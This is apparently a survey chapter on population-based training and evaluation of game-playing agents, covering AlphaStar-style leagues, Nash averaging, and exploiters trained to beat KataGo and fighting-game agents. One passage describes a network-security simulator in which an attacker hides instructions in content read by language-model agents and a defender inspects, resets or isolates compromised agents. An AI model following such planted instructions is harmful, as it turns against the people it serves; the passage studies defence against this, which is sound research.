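Tencent's researchers began with a close copy of AlphaStar's method, using one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. Slow exploiter training was a large part of the problem. AlphaStar's exploiters could be reset to the imitation agent and catch up with the main agents in about a day. Tencent's system would have needed more than ten days for the same number of training steps, and with fewer steps its exploiters could hardly catch up. The main agent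 therefore had too few strong opponents to make it vary its play.

Han and colleagues introduced exploiters that needed less time to become useful:

- **Specific exploiters** start from imitation agents that specialise in one human strategy or type of unit, such as an early attack with workers.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** continue from the past exploiter that does best against the main agent, instead of starting again.
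- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If no suitable one exists, they start again.

The final league combined the first and third ideas. Han and colleagues also gave the main agent a few hand-written rules, such as preparing a counter after seeing a flying unit. For the last 15 of the 57 days of training, they added a penalty for moving too far from the main agent's previous saved version. Their imitation agent was weak, so staying close only to it would have held the main agent back.

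They compared these changes in week-long runs. The new exploiters produced a much wider range of units and made the main agent stronger, although the league was only slightly better than the copy of AlphaStar's league. The rules added little, while the new penalty clearly improved both the main agents and the league. The experiment supports using varied exploiters, but it shows that changes to the learning method can matter at least as much as the choice of opponents.

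TStarBot-X won 35 of its 36 games against four players at Master or Grandmaster level. No player faced it more than 13 times, so these matches also give little evidence of what a well-prepared opponent could do.

AlphaStar's Zerg agent also showed little variety. Han and colleagues found that it used only four types of fighting or support unit in all its Zerg-against-Zerg games on Battle.net. Matches between two Zerg players may encourage a narrow style, and training with all three races may have kept AlphaStar's league more diverse than the smaller one.

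### Giving exploiters a direction

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, noticed a related problem in their own reconstruction of AlphaStar. Exploiters became less effective as the main agent improved. An exploiter that could try any strategy rarely found one that still worked. Their system, ROA-Star, gives each exploiter a human build order as its goal until its next reset, so the exploiter has fewer strategies to search.

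ROA-Star keeps the original kind of exploiter and adds two goal-conditioned kinds. The first starts from a copy of the main agent and follows build orders with which the main agent often wins. Because it already plays the strategy well, it can concentrate on small improvements in controlling its units. The second starts from the imitation agent and follows build orders that the main agent follows badly. It earns a reward for each correct item up to its first mistake, so it can't collect easy rewards while skipping the important parts of the strategy.

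The agents also learn to predict what the opponent is hiding, and they earn a reward when scouting improves the prediction. Huang and colleagues tested these changes in five-day runs and measured each main agent's lowest win rate against the main agents from the other runs:

| Method | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen goals for exploiters | 12% |
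| With predicting and scouting | 19% |
| With the two new kinds of exploiter | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both sets of changes | 50% |

Giving exploiters any goal helped, choosing the goals carefully helped more, and the combination was much better than either change alone. Only part of ROA-Star's advantage comes from its league, because predicting the opponent's strategy is not a way of choosing opponents.

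After ten days of training with equal computing power, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent in either league was 44%, compared with 1% for the reconstructed AlphaStar. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%. The original AlphaStar trained longer and with far more computing power, so the comparison applies to the methods at this scale, not to the finished agents.

Huang and colleagues also had three professionals each play 20 Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map against the final ROA-Star agent, which had trained for 50 days. They encouraged the players to try different ways of beating it. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played.

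The paper concludes that nobody found a strategy that could beat the agent continually. This describes the results fairly, but the trend suggests more games might have changed them. With 20 games, each win rate also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Choosing opponents in team games

OpenAI Five, a system for the five-a-side game Dota 2, relied more on self-play than AlphaStar did. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The games against past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", the paper's name for the kind of forgetting described earlier.

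Each past version $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and versions with higher scores appear more often. A new version joins every ten iterations with a score equal to the highest in the pool. When the current agent beats a past version, that version's score changes as follows:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions, $p_i$ is the probability of choosing version $i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for rarely chosen versions having fewer chances to lose points. An agent that improves quickly soon plays old versions only rarely, but it meets a wider range of them if progress slows.

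OpenAI Five beat a professional team and, as Vinyals and colleagues report, 99.4% of online players. It played with a limited choice of characters and some simplified rules, and it used hand-designed rewards and 1,536 graphics processors. Its success shows that a simple rule for choosing past opponents can be enough in a very large system, but it doesn't show how much the 20% of games against past opponents contributed.

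Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a population differently in Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents learned at the same time by playing with and against one another, usually in matches between agents of similar skill. Each also developed its own internal rewards, because winning or losing a match gave it too little guidance. In a large tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. The population was used both to supply opponents and to improve the rewards, so the result cannot be credited to the choice of opponents alone.

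### Double oracle in network security

Recent simulations of network security stay closer to the original PSRO loop than these game agents do. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) models a contest between an attacker and a defender on a network of ten devices. The contest is based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US critical infrastructure. Both sides are trained with double oracle, using reinforcement learning for the responses.

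They compared the resulting defence with simple alternatives, including one that scans the network every seven days and resets it every 30. These are the average payoffs against the trained attacker:

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | 1,328 | −14.7 |
| None | 1,274 | −38.4 |
| Fixed schedule | 840 | −442.2 |

The double oracle defence was the best of the three for the defender but the worst at limiting the attacker. This is possible because the game is not zero-sum. The defender also earns rewards for ordinary work on the network, which scans and resets interrupt. A good defence in this model therefore balances security against lost work, which may not be a security team's goal.

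The trained attacker was not the best against every defence either. Against the fixed schedule, it scored 840, while an attacker that moved at random scored 1,044. Lanier and Vorobeychik take the success of the two trained strategies against each other as confirmation of an approximate equilibrium. That conclusion is too strong, because the alternatives were all simple and a newly trained attacker might do better.

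Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) extended their method to networks of up to 10,000 devices in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*. They added a component that picks out a few important devices at each step, so the agent does not have to consider them all. With 10,000 devices, the component picks four. The new method's average payoff per device was 0.140 with 1,000 devices and 0.010 with 10,000, compared with 0.070 and 0.006 for the original method.

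These figures are evidence that the loop can run on large networks, but not that its strategies are robust. Each average comes from only two random seeds. The score also appears to average the attacker's and defender's payoffs, and a higher joint payoff does not imply lower exploitability. The paper defines the contest as a zero-sum game, in which that average would always be zero.

Lanier and colleagues, whose method fills in only part of a payoff table, do measure exploitability. One of their two simulators models a network of language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in content the agents read, and the defender can inspect, reset or isolate agents that seem to be following them. With six policies per side already scored, the researchers added a seventh to each side, which left 13 entries to fill. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one entry, while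 a version that chose entries at random needed four. But each side could switch only among its seven saved policies, so the result measures how well the method solves a given table, not how well the defence would perform against a new attack.

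## What a score against past policies can and cannot show

Researchers often test a finished agent against a fixed set of opponents, called the evaluation pool. The easiest pool to obtain is the population that training has already produced. An agent that loses to a member of the pool over enough games has a real weakness, but one that loses to none of them may still be easy to beat, because the pool may not contain an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

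### A lower bound on exploitability

Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average payoff of an opponent $\pi$ against the tested strategy $\sigma$. In a symmetric zero-sum game,

$$\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{pool}} u(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all }\pi} u(\pi,\sigma) = \text{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

An agent's worst result against a pool of opponents gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because an opponent outside the pool might beat it by more. Adding opponents to the pool can raise this bound but never lower it.

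Suppose the pool contains "always rock" and "always scissors", and the tested agent always plays rock. It ties with the first and beats the second every time, so it averages +0.5. No opponent in the pool beats it, so its measured exploitability is zero. An agent that plays all three hands with equal probability averages zero against the same pool, so it scores lower. If "always paper" is then added, the rock agent loses every match against it, which shows that its true exploitability was 1 even before the addition.

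Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much testing against a fixed pool missed for the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Hennes and colleagues later used as test opponents. Each program's worst loss to any program in the pool averaged 316.1 points over 1,000 throws. The researchers then trained eight new opponents against each program, and the worst loss to any of the eight averaged 420.3 points. The average worst loss within the pool was therefore about 75% of the average with trained opponents. Most of the pool's programs came from independent programmers, so testing against a pool from a single training run might well reveal less. The trained opponents may also have missed weaknesses.

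The bound holds for true averages, but measured averages are also affected by luck. Nobody can exploit a player who picks hands at random, but one such player had a measured worst loss of 9.31 in one of the paper's tests, which averaged about 50 matches per opponent. An average over 50 random matches is typically off by 3.7 points, so the worst loss against 43 opponents should be about 8 by chance alone. Several learning agents in the paper had worst losses between 8 and 10, so those losses are not evidence that anyone could exploit them.

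### Policies from the same training run

No saved policy can score above zero against the final Nash mixture from PSRO, so the mixture is sure to pass a test against its own population. This is true even after the first round, when the population may contain only "always rock". The test can reveal a faulty solver or an inaccurate payoff table, but it can't reveal a weakness that no policy in the population exploits.

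A single agent isn't guaranteed to score well against past policies, but training has adjusted it to beat them. The saved policies also tend to share its starting network, architecture, rewards and learning method. If none of them learned a certain early attack, the agent has had no practice against it and no saved policy can test for it. The laser tag experiments on joint policy correlation showed that even opponents trained with a different random seed can expose habits that a run's own policies don't. Strong Go programs have also lost to newly trained opponents.

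A high rating within a group of agents doesn't protect an agent from being exploited by a new opponent either. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, researchers froze the highest-rated agent from a league and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent won about 94% of the time.

### Averages depend on who is in the pool

Averaging adds a different problem. In the four-policy example, B wins 20% of its games against A, 70% against C and 75% against D, for an average of 55%. If the pool contains five copies of D, the average becomes

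$$\frac{20 + 70 + 5\times 75}{7} = 66.4\%$$

although B plays exactly as before. Copies can also change the ranking. With three copies of C and one of D, B averages 61% and A only 55%, so B comes out ahead of a policy that beats it 80% of the time. This can happen by accident. A system that saves a policy at regular intervals will save many near-copies of any style that it keeps for a long time.

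Elo ratings have the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo is essentially an average too, taken over the logarithm of the odds of winning. It also proposes a multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent extra numbers to represent cycles. In the AlphaGo cycle described earlier, ordinary Elo gave the version relying on the move-suggesting network a 59% chance of beating the version relying on the position-judging network. The true figure was 30%, and multidimensional Elo gave 28%. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that copies of an agent can still distort the multidimensional rating.

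Opponents that are similar but not identical can also change which strategy has the highest average score. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs and a penalty for matching the opponent. They filled the pool with random mixtures of the three hands. Rock had the highest average when the mixtures were spread evenly, but scissors did when most of them were close to paper.

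Selecting agents by such a rating can also narrow what they learn. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated a leaderboard on which each new language model had to achieve the highest Elo rating so far. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common in the test prompts. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best average score against an unbalanced pool of opponents selects for the same kind of specialisation.

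### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution to the problem of copies is Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium instead of counting them equally. It has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate $p_{ij}$ into log-odds, $A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. An even match gives 0, and a 75% win rate gives about 1.10.
2. Treat these numbers as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and find its Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
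3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that equilibrium mixture.

In the four-policy example, the weights are 32% for A, 15% for B, 53% for C and 0% for D. They differ slightly from the earlier Nash weights because log-odds stretch the larger margins. The three policies in the cycle, A, B and C, tie with a rating of 0, and D gets −0.31.

Copies of a policy don't affect the ratings, because they split its equilibrium weight. This makes it safe to include every available opponent, and the only drawback is having to play more games.

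The ratings can be unstable, however. As shown earlier, the equilibrium switches to A alone if C's win rate against A falls below 50%. B's rating would then drop from 0 to −1.39 without any change in B's own results. D would get −1.10 and rank above B, even though B beats D 75% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this.

Another objection is that the equilibrium may use very few opponents and ignore most of the data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes this criticism about test tasks, and adds that a method unaffected by duplicate tasks gives the user no way to mark some tasks as more important. The same applies to opponents. A game developer may reasonably care most about the playing styles customers use, and an ordinary weighted average is better suited to that.

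Nash averaging also can't account for opponents missing from the pool. If the pool contains only rock and scissors, the equilibrium is rock, which gets the top rating no matter how many copies of each there are. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this limitation as "garbage in, garbage out" and recommend using the method with a diverse set of agents.

### Newer rating methods

Nash averaging works only in two-player zero-sum games. Marris and colleagues developed deviation ratings, which also stay the same when copies of a strategy are added, but work for any number of players and in games with shared interests. The ratings use a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. A strategy's rating is the change in payoff for a player who switches to it, which is at most zero. The algorithm makes the largest of these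 changes as low as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach that limit, and repeats the process for the rest. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

Another experiment tested whether deviation ratings help to improve a population. Each run started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, selecting by either deviation ratings or simple averages brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. The case for the more complicated deviation ratings therefore seems stronger outside zero-sum games, at least in this simple test.

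In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that addresses changes in the test conditions. They start from the maximal lottery, voting theorists' name for the Nash equilibrium of a table of winning margins. They found that it can favour a language model that does well overall but badly with some groups of users. On votes from LMArena, where people compare models' answers, the ordinary lottery put all its weight on one model, which was noticeably weaker in some languages. Their robust lottery maximises the worst result over all the groups, and it spread its weight over four models. It also ignores weaker copies, meaning variants that never do better than the original against any opponent. For a game agent, the groups could be maps or starting positions.

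*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the choice of winner vary with the context, such as the subject of a question. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested resistance to copies by adding eight near-copies to a group of eight agents and checking how well various methods still ranked the originals. All these methods start from recorded results, so an opponent with no recorded results cannot affect their output.

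### The worst result over a fixed pool

Reporting the worst result instead of the average avoids the problem of copies without solving for an equilibrium. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for agents that learn StarCraft II only from recorded human games, takes this approach. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, test each agent against seven fixed opponents: one of the game's built-in bots and six reference agents. If $f(p,q)$ is agent $p$'s probability of beating opponent $q$, averaged over the races, then

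$$\text{robustness}(p) = \min_{q\,\in\,\text{pool}} f(p,q)$$

The paper's formula subtracts this minimum from one, but its published scores (3% for the built-in bot and 100% for the final AlphaStar) fit the minimum itself.

The last column below is the win rate that each agent's Elo rating would predict against the top agent in the pool.

| Agent | Robustness | Elo | Predicted win rate against the top agent |
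|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 50% | 1578 | 50% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 43% | 1563 | 48% |
| Offline actor-critic | 43% | 1548 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 36% | 1485 | 37% |
| MuZero Supervised without search | 30% | 1425 | 29% |
| Imitation | 25% | 1380 | 24% |
| Built-in bot | 3% | 1000 | 3% |

The predictions are so close to the robustness scores that the second measure adds very little to the first. Each agent's worst opponent is apparently just the strongest agent in the pool, or close to it, and not one that exploits a particular weakness. This is unsurprising, because the six reference agents share an architecture and learned from the same recordings. (The top agent's own score is probably 50% because the pool contains a copy of it.)

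The final AlphaStar's perfect score is more misleading, because Grandmaster players had already beaten that agent with cannon rushes and other uncommon strategies, and no agent in the pool played like them. Mathieu and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy would be certain to maximise their measure if the pool contained every mixed strategy in the game. They also note that Elo stops working once an agent beats every opponent, and that researchers must then add new ones.

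### Separating the average from the worst case

The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark tests an agent against a pool of 25 competition entries from around 2000 and 18 simpler programs that the organiser supplied, some of them deliberately weak. The agent's population return is its average result per match against a randomly chosen program. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to the program that does best against it. The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability, giving the two equal weight.

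Both are necessary because random play is safe but never takes advantage of a weak opponent, while a player who aggressively predicts the opponent's moves can win heavily against most programs and lose badly to one. The table combines results from the original benchmark with results that Hennes and colleagues obtained in 2026 from language models that write policies as code.

| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
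|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL, trained on the pool | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Phasenbott, a competition entry | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Code written with revisions and five opponents' source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code written by evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Code written with no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
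| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The system that received no information about its opponents had an average return of 135.3, compared with 50.5 for evolutionary search. But its worst loss was 614.2 points, about 24 times that of evolutionary search. The average barely reflects this loss, because losing by 614 points to one of 43 programs lowers the average by only 14 points compared with a tie. The 614.2 figure is a lower bound on the system's worst possible loss, since a new opponent might beat it by more.

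PopRL's score needs a different caution because PopRL practised against the same 43 programs that produced the score, as well as against another learning agent of its own kind. Lanctot and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity on a simpler agent with the same learning method. When that agent trained and tested on the whole pool, its return was about 220. When it trained on 33 programs and faced the other ten, its return was only 120 to 130, averaged over 50 different splits. It still won comfortably against the unfamiliar programs, so it had learned something general, but its return was over 40% lower.

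The worst-case measure depends on the pool containing programs that can exploit an agent's mistakes. Extending the benchmark to another game would require a new set of hand-written opponents.

### What pools are good for

Past policies are the right opponents for detecting forgetting, because an agent that has forgotten can no longer beat players it used to beat. In the StarCraft II experiments, testing against past policies revealed forgetting that Elo ratings did not show.

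A fixed pool of old opponents can also track progress. Rising results against a varied pool are evidence of real improvement, whereas an agent that beats only its latest opponent may be cycling through the same strategies, as in matching pennies. Once the agent beats every opponent in the pool almost every time, the pool can't measure further progress.

The third use is regression testing, in which developers rerun the same matches after every change to check that nothing has broken. With 50 opponents and 400 games each, this takes 20,000 games and no training. The lowest of the 50 measured win rates is usually too low because of noise. An agent that truly wins 60% of its games against every opponent would typically have a lowest measured rate of about 54%. Developers can check whether a drop is real by playing a new set of games against that opponent.

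### Building a better pool

The most important improvement is to keep some opponents out of training. *StratFormer* (2026) trains poker agents to adapt to their opponents, using 50 opponents that range from nearly unexploitable to very weak. It uses a second set of opponents to choose the training settings and a third for the final test. The last two sets should be separate because developers can overfit to a pool by choosing settings that happen to do well against it, even if the agent never trains on it. But *StratFormer* generates its training and test opponents by the same method with different random seeds, so the test covers only new examples of a familiar type.

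*AlphaExploitem* (2026), another poker agent, plays against two pools of opponents, one of simple strategies from its training and one of varied, hand-written strategies it has never played against. Scoring the pools separately is more useful than combining them, because a large gap between the scores is a sign of overfitting.

Opponents from separate training runs are the easiest to add, and they can expose habits that one run's policies share. Opponents built with different methods should add more variety. These could include agents with other architectures and rewards, programs that search ahead or follow hand-written rules, and imitations of human players. DeepMind's validation agents for AlphaStar provided some of this variety, although they used AlphaStar's own learning method and human data.

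Researchers also need to share their pools of opponents. Rudolph and colleagues complain that papers on imperfect-information games use different opponents, so their results can't be compared directly. The rock-paper-scissors programs are public, so Hennes and colleagues could compare their agents with results from three years earlier.

No single score measures every aspect of how well an agent plays. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, separately tests agents on matches with familiar teams, matches with unfamiliar teams, and exploitability, which it estimates by training a new opponent. An agent could do well in both kinds of match and still be easy to exploit.

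Human players can contribute strategies that no learning agent has found, especially if they can play many games and study the agent between them. They are slow and expensive, but developers can save the games the humans win and write programs that repeat the winning strategies, so that each one becomes a permanent test. If the developers train the agent against one of those programs, that program is no longer a held-out opponent, and they need to find another.

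## Testing an agent with newly trained opponents

Developers who run out of unfamiliar opponents can train new ones. They freeze the finished agent and train an exploiter, a policy trained only to beat it. AlphaStar's league used exploiters during training to strengthen its main agents, but in a test the frozen agent learns nothing from the matches. The exploiter's score is a lower bound on exploitability, like the agent's worst result against a fixed pool, but it is often tighter because the exploiter searches for the agent's weaknesses.

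### Running the test

The test has three steps:

1. Freeze the agent exactly as people will use it, including any search it does before each move and any randomness in its choices.
2. Train an exploiter against it by reinforcement learning, and record how much training this takes.
3. Play a new set of matches, and report the exploiter's score together with its training budget.

Randomness matters in the first step because an exploiter can take advantage of predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays paper 34% of the time and the other hands 33% each has almost no weakness. If the tester freezes a version that always plays its most likely hand, an exploiter can beat it every round with scissors. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a system for competitive Pokémon, always makes its most likely move in tests against opponents that don't adapt, since they can't learn to take advantage of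 it. It randomises its moves when it plays people online, so an exploiter should face the randomised version.

New matches are necessary because the best score during training is partly luck. Suppose an exploiter's true win rate is 50%, and the tester measures it 50 times during training, over 100 games each time. The highest of the 50 results will typically be about 61%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tested a Liar's Poker agent called Solly, reduced this problem by averaging each exploiter's last ten evaluations, each of 1,000 rounds.

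An exploiter's score depends partly on how long it was trained. *NashPG* (2025) trained a new exploiter from scratch against each saved version of its agent in large games, always for 10,000 updates. This makes the versions comparable, but it doesn't show how well an exploiter would do with 100,000 updates. Solly's results are similarly ambiguous. Exploiters earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and less against later versions. Solly may have become more robust, or the exploiters' learning method may have worked less well against the later versions.

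### Approximate exploitability

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. Larger games need an approximation, and earlier methods relied on poker-specific knowledge. *Approximate exploitability*, by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, introduced a more general method that learns the best response using reinforcement learning and search.

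The method adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. Before each move, AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations and assumes its opponent will reply as AlphaZero itself would. The exploiter's search instead uses the target's policy to predict the replies. The exploiter can therefore find good moves that ordinary search would reject because of a strong reply that the target never finds.

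A tester can check a method like this in a small game by calculating an agent's exact exploitability, then training an exploiter against the same agent and comparing its score with the exact figure. If the exact figure is 0.40 and the exploiter scores 0.38, it has found 95% of the possible gain. The check should include several kinds of agent, because a method may find crude mistakes but miss subtle ones. Passing the check is encouraging, but a method that works in a small poker game may still fail in Go.

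Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an exploiter trained with Timbers and colleagues' method won 90% of Go games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search. The exploiter won 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

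A successful exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the agent has none, because the exploiter's reward, learning method, starting point or length of training may be at fault. For example, the network attacker described earlier needed a better reward to do much damage. An untrained exploiter may also lose too often to learn much, so *VGC-Bench* starts its exploiters as copies of an agent that imitates human players.

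### Beating KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learns by self-play and searches before each move. Training the network they attacked took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

Their exploiter could place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The exploiter started with a randomly initialised network and first played early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, then to versions that searched more deeply.

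The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It relied on a trick involving the end of the game, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that blocked the trick. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when the researchers trained a new exploiter against the patched program, it found a different and more serious weakness. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

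| KataGo's search per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. The exploiter used only 600 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. On the payoff scale, the result at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

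The second exploiter trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used for KataGo. It won by leading KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of stones, although it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the group.

These results form a cycle: KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the exploiter, which beats KataGo. In the layered model described earlier, a player as weak as the exploiter should lose to KataGo every time. Wang and colleagues present the cycle as evidence against the idea that play becomes mostly transitive at high skill levels. Cycles could still be rare among strong players, but KataGo's strength didn't protect it from a much weaker specialist.

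Many enthusiasts and professionals had also played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way. Tests on earlier versions would have been a poor guide to the latest version's weaknesses. An exploiter that beat the latest network did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. An exploiter for that earliest version did poorly against both later ones.

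### Transfer to other Go programs

Without retraining, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves its opponents played.

People transferred the strategy to other programs much more successfully than the exploiter did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the exploiter's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The exploiter's low win rates therefore made the weakness look much less widespread than it was. Training a new exploiter against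 each program would have been a fairer test.

### Defending against yesterday's attacker

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions based on the second exploiter's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as people found variations of the strategy. The original exploiter soon became almost useless against new versions of KataGo.

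Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how much protection this gave. The defended version of KataGo never lost to the original exploiter. They then trained the exploiter further against the defended version, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, and it won 92% of games with only a slight variation of its old strategy.

They also tried a more thorough defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the frozen exploiter and the rest were self-play. With a moderate amount of search, the final version beat all the exploiters it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. But it lost to newly trained exploiters, a weakness that testing against only the old ones would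 have missed.

The table gives results for these two defences and for a third program with a different kind of network. Training for the exploiters continued from an older exploiter, except in the two rows marked "separate". Those exploiters started from a much earlier stage of Wang and colleagues' training, to encourage different strategies.

| Target | Exploiter | Target's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
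|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continued | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Separate | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Continued | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Continued | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a different network | Continued | 65,536 | 78% |

The separate exploiter in the second row found a new kind of weakness using 6% as much compute as KataGo's training. The one in the fifth row used less than 5% as much compute as its target, but its win rate fell to 4% when the target searched with 4,096 visits. The defences therefore increased the compute needed to train exploiters and made them less effective against deep search, but they did not make KataGo safe.

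In three of the nine rounds (five, six and eight), the exploiters did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. But the final exploiter, which trained for longer, beat every version from every round, even with deep search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck. A developer who stopped after one of those three rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

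### What explains the weakness

One possible explanation is the network architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. The other programs that lost to this strategy probably use convolutional networks too.

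Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. It won two of its three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches top human level with 32,768 visits. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained exploiter (last row of the table). With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original exploiter, which had never trained against a transformer.

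This shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network, but the architecture could still contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer or another design might not have the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent that plays only against itself meets an opponent that evaluates positions the same way. If both misevaluate the same kind of group, training does not push either to create one or learn to attack it. All the programs that lost used similar self-play training, which fits this explanation. But none of the experiments changed the self-play, so the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally. Testing the explanation would require a Go program of similar strength trained against a varied population. They suggest PSRO as one way to find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they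 did not try it.

A third possibility is that KataGo needed more adversarial training, meaning practice against attacks. The experiments show that neither a small number of example positions nor nine rounds against successive exploiters is enough, but they can't rule out that a larger and more varied programme would be. Protecting KataGo against any one fixed exploiter took little compute, but training the exploiters for the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defence. All nine exploiters also used versions of the same basic strategy, so KataGo had little variety to learn from. Faster ways to find different attacks, or a learning method that generalises better from each one, might change the outcome.

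### Fighting games

Exploiters have also beaten agents from population training. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared five training methods in Street Fighter II, a two-player fighting game, with both players using the same character. All five started from a baseline agent that had trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each method, trained exploiters against it with PPO until they stopped improving, and repeated this with three random seeds. They tested agents for the left and right sides of the screen separately:

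| Method | Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

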